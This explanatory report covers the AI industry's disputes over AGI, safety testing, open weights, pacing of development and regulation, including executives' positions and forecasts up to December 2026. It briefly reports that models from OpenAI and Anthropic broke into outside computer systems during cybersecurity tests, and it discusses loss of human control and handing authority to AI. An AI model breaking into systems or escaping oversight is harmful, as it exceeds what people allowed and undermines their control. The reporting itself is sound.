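# The split inside the AI industry over AGI, guardrails and regulation

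## What is the AI industry divided about, and how did the division begin?

The companies and investors behind the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast to develop it and who may set limits on it. Some think AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could wipe out humanity or escape human control, and they want binding safety rules. Others think the rules are the greater danger, because they could delay cures, give China the lead or leave the technology in the hands of a few firms. Most of the people and money in the dispute are American. The parties include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google and its laboratory DeepMind; Meta; the chipmaker Nvidia; and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. All of them stand to gain or lose money from the outcome. The dispute is about a decade old,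 and much of it began inside OpenAI.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies define it differently, and OpenAI itself has used two definitions. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". One could try to check the first definition against the labour market, but it is hard to see how to check the second. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles that give AGI less prominence than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

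Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

Guardrails are limits and checks on building or releasing AI. A company can adopt them, for instance by holding back a model that fails a safety test, or a law can impose them. Preemption is when a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) explains that New York and California have passed AI safety laws, and that accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation) want a federal law to override them.

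A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download, alter and run the model. This spreads the technology and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise it. It also means that the developer cannot take the model back, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) points out that no company can then monitor or restrict what people do with it.

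### Three questions, often argued as one

The AI industry is divided over how soon AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and who should decide on safeguards. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people in the industry often argue as if it did.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide people by whether they think AGI will transform society, a question they treat as logically prior to whether the change will help or harm. "Transformationalists" think it will, and "skeptics" doubt it. The transformationalists include both the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how advanced AI might threaten humanity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s and calls this our "destiny".

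Fisher and Severini also argue that technical knowledge does not explain most of the disagreement. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". His remark is weak evidence about other people's reasons, but people with similar training look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions, so something other than training must explain part of the disagreement.

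People who agree on the other questions can still disagree about who should decide. Two people may both think AI is very dangerous, but one trusts a government to slow it down while the other trusts only a careful company. According to Axios, in July 2026 Altman wanted government to control the tools for slowing AI, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented wide access as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

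### Existential to what?

"Existential" in this debate first meant a threat to the survival of humanity. The usage owes much to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, describes their reasoning. They define an existential risk as one that could destroy humanity and everything of value that later generations would have produced, and they think it deserves attention "no matter how improbable" it is. They multiply the chance of a loss by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight million expected deaths. Including future generations makes the loss so large that even a tiny chance of it can outweigh nearly every other cause.

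This is how effective altruists came to rank rogue AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The method's greatest weakness is that the answer depends largely on the small probability someone chooses, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

Opponents of regulation worry about the survival of American power, political freedom, or small companies that cannot afford a large company's compliance staff. Axios describes the two sides as holding "competing theories of danger". In its account, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fear that concentrated control will weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. The remedies conflict because publishing a model's weights counters a monopoly on its capabilities but also makes them harder to contain.

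The two meanings do not divide people neatly, though. Amodei, the executive best known for fearing extinction, also fears for political freedom. Vox notes that he worries about authoritarian governments using AI to dominate their populations permanently, as well as about lone killers with engineered viruses and AI that turns on humanity.

### OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and donors committed $1 billion. Greg Brockman, its technology chief, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote the announcement. They wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were almost too large to picture, and that so was the harm it might do if people made or used it badly. They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and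 evenly distributed as possible". People who feared runaway machines and people who feared a monopoly could have agreed with this, and for some years both worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter already showed the tension between competing to build AGI and building it safely. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it also insisted that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough. By this reasoning, OpenAI had to stay near the front of the race to make it safe, and Anthropic's leaders now defend their own company with much the same argument.

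Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to research director. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. The usual explanation, which Vox repeats, is that they thought Altman was putting speed before safety. Hagey and Jin (2026) give a messier account in a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, that draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies.

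Part of the division is over principle. In 2016, in the San Francisco group house where the Amodeis lived, Brockman argued that AI developers needed to tell all Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, the founder of an effective-altruist philanthropy, thought it wiser to tell the government first. The next year Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, he named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was tantamount to treason and considered quitting.

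The other conflicts could have happened in any company. When Musk left in early 2018, Altman promised Dario Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project. Dario Amodei felt that Altman played down his contribution, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to see Barack Obama without telling him. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman later went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

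In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* treats this history as good support for the safety explanation, with personal slights and a power struggle also playing a part. That seems about right, but it leaves out the awkward fact that Amodei's own team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that put OpenAI ahead. Everyone in the quarrel was pushing AI forward, and they fell out largely over who could be trusted to do it. The people who now describe those years work, or used to work, for two rivals that were both preparing to go public, which is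 a reason to treat their accounts of each other's motives with some care.

### The letters of 2023 and the accelerationists

Few people outside the field followed the debate until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Two public statements changed that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories wanted the time used to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total has since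 passed 31,000.

The second statement, published on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

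The sentence contains no date, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. An Economist article, *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), said later that year that none of the companies behind the sentence had paused work on stronger models.

The opposing movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, already existed when the pause letter appeared. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces it to posts by a few Twitter users on 31 May and 1 June 2022, some ten months earlier. The name is a jab at effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos". Fortune (2023) reported that Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of an AI hardware startup. Followers call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

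In July 2022, beff argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of doing so. The post also argues that competing firms will discover what is useful by trying many different things, whereas regulators work from crude models of a system too chaotic to steer. It concludes that regulation suppresses variety and slows civilisation down, and that people should help civilisation accelerate. It adds that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not remain human.

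The argument about markets is old and does not depend on the physics. The physics alone is weak support, because an outcome is not good merely because the universe tends towards it. A commenter on the post made this objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to return her nutrients to the soil.

Most people who took up the label seem to have ignored the thermodynamic theory behind it. Vox finds that mainstream accelerationism amounts to great optimism about AI and a libertarian view of regulation. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains its appeal as a reaction to technologists who publicly worried about their own work, with the two letters as the chief example. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, both embraced it. When pressed, the founders were less reckless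 than their jokes suggested. They said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare and objected to fear as the main guide. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, formalised a position that many technology executives already held, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

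On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. By then the non-profit governed a commercial business, which it had restructured in 2019 to raise capital. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and on 21 November OpenAI decided to take him back.

Many people saw a fight between caution and speed. The Economist called it the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers" and "boomers", but said the board's reasons were unclear.

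A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the only formal inquiry into Sam Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a loss of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the review itself, and Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary did not give a full explanation.

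More details about Altman's dismissal emerged under oath in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he had then signed a letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, accused him of "creating chaos" but had wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

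Although none of that is about safety on its face, some of the particular complaints are. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The release of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs for the directors, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted for the dismissal, testified that she increasingly doubted whether the non-profit board had meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

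The directors probably removed Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them, not to slow AI down. Some of the statements they doubted were about safety checks the board was there to oversee. It is still unknown how much this mattered to each director. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't clarify the board's motives because the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity.

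### The line from accelerationists to "doomers"

Journalists usually describe the division as a spectrum. Vox puts accelerationists at one end and "doomers" (usually a hostile label) at the other. Doomers think AI is almost certain to cause human extinction unless someone radically constrains it. Anthropic sits towards the worried end, and OpenAI, Meta and Google lean the other way.

Hardly any chief executive of a large AI company takes an extreme position on either side. Amodei asks for regulation, but wants rules that "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". In 2023 Altman called for guardrails while releasing new products. Even Anthropic looks reckless to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for some two decades and believes the company will probably get everyone killed.

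A single line is a useful picture of the split, but it can represent only one question. People at both ends believe machines will surpass humans, and the skeptics who disagree have no place on the line. The line also leaves out commercial interests. The Economist noted in 2023 that the worried firms tended to be rich early leaders that kept their models closed, while their opponents were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and preferred open models. Meta was an exception, a giant that released its Llama model openly and unexpectedly became a champion of startups.

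## Where do the main companies and executives stand now?

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted outsiders to test frontier models and supported slowing development to some degree. Meta and Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft welcomed a slower pace but did not want a few laboratories to set it. The companies divided along different lines on open weights. Most of these positions developed over about six months, beginning with a proposal from Amodei in June.

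### Who would test models, and who could block them

Before June, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, which would make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are visible enough for binding rules.

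Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to a qualified outside tester. The tester would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wants the law to let the government block models only for those four risks, and to protect companies from political favouritism.

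On 14 July Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body", which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He thought the body would probably need industry money to attract good technical staff and pay for the computing that large tests require. According to Axios, its reviews would start out voluntary but could become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. One worry is that companies would be paying their own examiner. Amodei's plan also allows for private testers, so it does not entirely remove that worry.

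Altman published a plan in the same few weeks. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared the three plans and found that they agreed on a good deal. All three proposed independent testing of frontier models before release and a single US-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. None proposed a broad crackdown on AI. They differed over how much power to give the government. Amodei's plan would give it a great deal, through a federal agency able to stop a release outright.

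OpenAI gave more detail about its position in September. According to Huamani, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote a post in favour of mandatory national safety requirements. His ideal federal law would include common tests, independent assessments, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also said that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws that strengthened AI safety, and that it would work with rival laboratories whether or not the government helped.

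### The open-weights letter

Openness became an urgent question in July because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and because Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, reached the frontier.

On 24 July Huang argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Axios reports that he rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Chips and distillation both help Chinese companies build powerful open models. Amodei did not support a blanket ban on open weights.

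A company can sign a letter in favour of open models and still keep its own best models closed, as OpenAI does. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI would accept for the most capable systems.

The letter understates the practical conflict. Under Amodei's June plan, the government could reverse a dangerous release, but not once the model's weights were public. It would have to decide on an open model before release, so a power to block releases would probably burden open developers more than Anthropic. Each man's position also suits his company's business. Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

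### The employees' petition

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a petition about pacing (deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon passed 1,200.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The paper therefore asks the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who wants the option but thinks a slowdown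 will probably never be necessary could sign it.

The request is modest, which helps explain why so many senior people signed it. Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines. Schulman wrote that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, also lists Amodei and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. It contrasts them with the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, most of whom came from outside the leading labs.

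The official accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, so employees of either company took little risk by signing. At Meta, by contrast, the chief scientist signed on the same day that Zuckerberg published his case against centralised control of AI, as Huxiu points out, so not everyone who builds Meta's models shared the chief executive's view.

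The petition shows that support for pacing reached the top of several research departments, including one whose chief executive opposed it. It can't show what most employees think, because people who felt strongly were the most likely to sign, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, or worried about a manager's reaction.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The petition asked for the option to slow down, and in September Amodei proposed that companies start doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he became convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly because of AI's growing role in its own development and an OpenAI test in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside systems. He sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

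The first is for every frontier company to embed outside safety evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of the other companies. He thinks nobody could verify a promise to slow down without such evaluators inside the companies.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver. In the third step, the United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

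Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In the following days he wrote that AI progress would remain rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because careful safety work and monitoring cost time and money. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman did not intend to wait for Congress. In July, by contrast, he had talked about building tools for a slowdown that might be needed later.

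Other executives agreed with parts of the plan. Huamani gives the fullest account of their replies:

- Hassabis said the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".
- Musk reposted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". Earlier in the summer, however, he had doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was safe to release. He preferred to give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they would have both the skill and a motive to find faults.
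- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but said that a handful of entities must not control the process. He wanted other countries, the wider industry and universities to take part.
- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of building advanced AI safely. His complaint was that Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes the safety problem worse.
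- Zuckerberg refused to join a coordinated slowdown. He said that every laboratory already has a duty, and good reason, to go no faster than safe training allows, and that companies face significant liability if their models do harm.
- Huang said "we don't need any new laws", and that each company should pace itself until it is confident in what it is releasing.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the move a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

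Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, objected more to Amodei as the author than to his diagnosis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Part of the plan already meets this objection, since Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The objection applies more to the second step, which requires someone to decide how fast is too fast, because in September Amodei gave the companies a large part in that decision.

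### Embedded evaluators

By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun the first step. Huamani writes that Amodei wanted the evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, report incidents, and check whether the company was keeping its promises. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

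Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each agrees its scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

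These are real concessions, because outsiders previously depended much more on what a company chose to show them. But they are weaker than the banking comparison implies. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while the evaluators work under an agreement with the company they are examining, and their job is to check and report. If they found a dangerous training run, they could tell people about it, but the company or a government would still have to decide whether to stop it.

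Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

### The quarrel over human control

In late November the executives also began to argue about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue that if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less once statistics show the cars are safer.

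Rival executives had been attacking the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that many people in AI safety circles expect a handover, though not all of them think it would be good.

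Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions and on Amodei's public remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which superintelligent systems distribute resources according to what they think deserves reward. But he said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

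Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought society might need to limit how independently AI builds other AI, and to slow some uses to give workers time to adapt.

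Anthropic's chief executive also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he called this "vibes-based" positioning. Suleyman, who had criticised Anthropic in September, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

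Amodei's distinction explains most of the remarks Mills collected, because a machine that makes a safety-critical decision about a car or a patient is not governing anyone. The remark about distributing resources is harder to explain, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. Amodei offered it as one possibility and said the principles of distribution could come from human values, so he was hardly proposing rule by machines. But neither he nor his critics have said at what point doing a task becomes governing. Altman and Wang also sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

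Mills reports that some AI leaders were also irritated because they privately feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash against the whole industry.

### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published his sequel, and Altman and Brockman published an essay of their own. Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them all:

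1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a commercial release, and it can also block a company's training or internal use of a model.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
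4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
5. The law should moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

His suggested speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period.

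In June, he wanted the government to be able to stop a model from reaching the public. By November he had gone much further, and his second principle would let the government stop a company from training a model. This follows from his new concern about self-improvement, since a model that helps build its successor can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

Amodei also opposes most preemption. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. As a first step, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period and delayed its next training run. But in November Amodei wrote that he still thought pausing "both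 infeasible and undesirable", although Constantin had described him in July as urging a coordinated pause.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. To track progress, they refer to perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

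This is a striking proposal from OpenAI, but the limits would be "evolving". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, because under the proposal companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Still, if the limits can be raised, they restrain a company only when someone outside it can refuse to raise them.

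Amodei's sequel had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who wanted him to go much further.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group supports the first three principles and the government's power to block models, and likes the idea of a waiting period. But it estimates, using its forecasting model, that even a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if companies complied throughout. These estimates are medians from very wide distributions and depend on the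 group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of Amodei's positions on state laws and liability. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. He also doubts Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because a leading company also makes its rivals move faster towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in his essay that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's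 record justifies it.

Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### Are there two camps?

The table sets out where the executives stood at the beginning of December.

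| | Who tests models? | Who can block a release? | Open weights | Slow development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Government agencies or testers they license, plus embedded evaluators | The government, which could also block training and internal use | Mandatory safety tests; no blanket ban | Yes, by law, but without a pause |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Independent assessors under common federal requirements | A US-led body could restrict access | OpenAI signed Huang's letter | Yes, with limits that change over time |
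| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The same body, if its reviews become binding | Google signed Huang's letter | Yes, in broad agreement with Amodei |
| Musk (xAI) | Rival companies | Doubts that officials have the knowledge to judge | — | Yes |
| Nadella (Microsoft) | Likes embedded evaluators | Broad representation, not a handful of entities | Microsoft signed Huang's letter | Yes |
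| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Each company | Each company | Meta signed Huang's letter; wants wide access | Not through coordination |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Each company | Each company, with no new laws | Organised the letter | Not through coordination |

On speed, there are roughly two camps, with Meta and Nvidia on one side and everybody else on the other, though they disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Zuckerberg and Huang both accept that a company should wait until it is confident in a model, but they deny that it needs to wait for its competitors or that a government should make it wait. Amodei and Altman think competition puts a company that waits alone at a disadvantage. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether companies' incentives are already good enough.

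The companies divide differently over openness. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined Meta and Nvidia in supporting open weights, while Anthropic emphasized testing and containment. OpenAI can consistently support both open models and pacing AI development as long as open models stay somewhat behind the frontier. If one caught up, as Kimi K3 did in July, a slowdown that applied only to the big laboratories would leave anyone with enough computing power free to keep improving the open model. OpenAI would then have to choose between its two positions or persuade open developers to accept the same limits.

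The executives agree least about who should govern. Those who favour a slower pace disagree about whether to trust a federal agency, an industry-funded body, competitors, or a broad coalition that includes universities and other countries. Musk reposted Amodei's essay, but he doubts that officials can do the job Amodei wants to give them. Nadella and Zuckerberg differ about a slowdown, but neither wants a few laboratories to set the pace for everyone. A law has to name somebody who can say no, so disagreement about who that should be could prevent one from passing even if every supporter of a slower pace agreed about the speed.

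## When does each faction expect AGI, and does that explain its position?

Amodei and Altman want binding rules, and both think AI is close to overtaking people. Zuckerberg has said that superintelligence is in sight, and Huang has said that AGI is already here, yet both resist new limits. Other people doubt that AGI is close but still want strict regulation. So when someone expects AGI doesn't determine their position on regulation, though it does affect which arguments they can use.

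### What each person has forecast

The table also includes four people from outside the companies' top management. David Sacks, an investor, was the White House AI adviser when he made his statement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case for expecting slow change. The statements in the last four rows date from before 2026, so the speakers may have changed their minds.

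| Person | Date of statement | What they expect | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | June 2026 | "Powerful AI", like a country of geniuses in a data centre | Likely if current trends last "a year or two longer" |
| Altman (OpenAI) | December 2026 | "The singularity" | Very soon, with no date |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | January 2026 | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have | An even chance by the end of the decade |
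| Musk (xAI) | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person, then smarter than everyone together | By the end of 2026 or 2027, then about 2030 or 2031 |
| Huang (Nvidia) | March 2026 | AI that could start a billion-dollar company | Already here |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "Now in sight", with no date |
| Sacks | August 2025 | A rapid take-off to superintelligence | Not happening |
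| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | AI transforming the economy | Over decades |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years, perhaps a decade |

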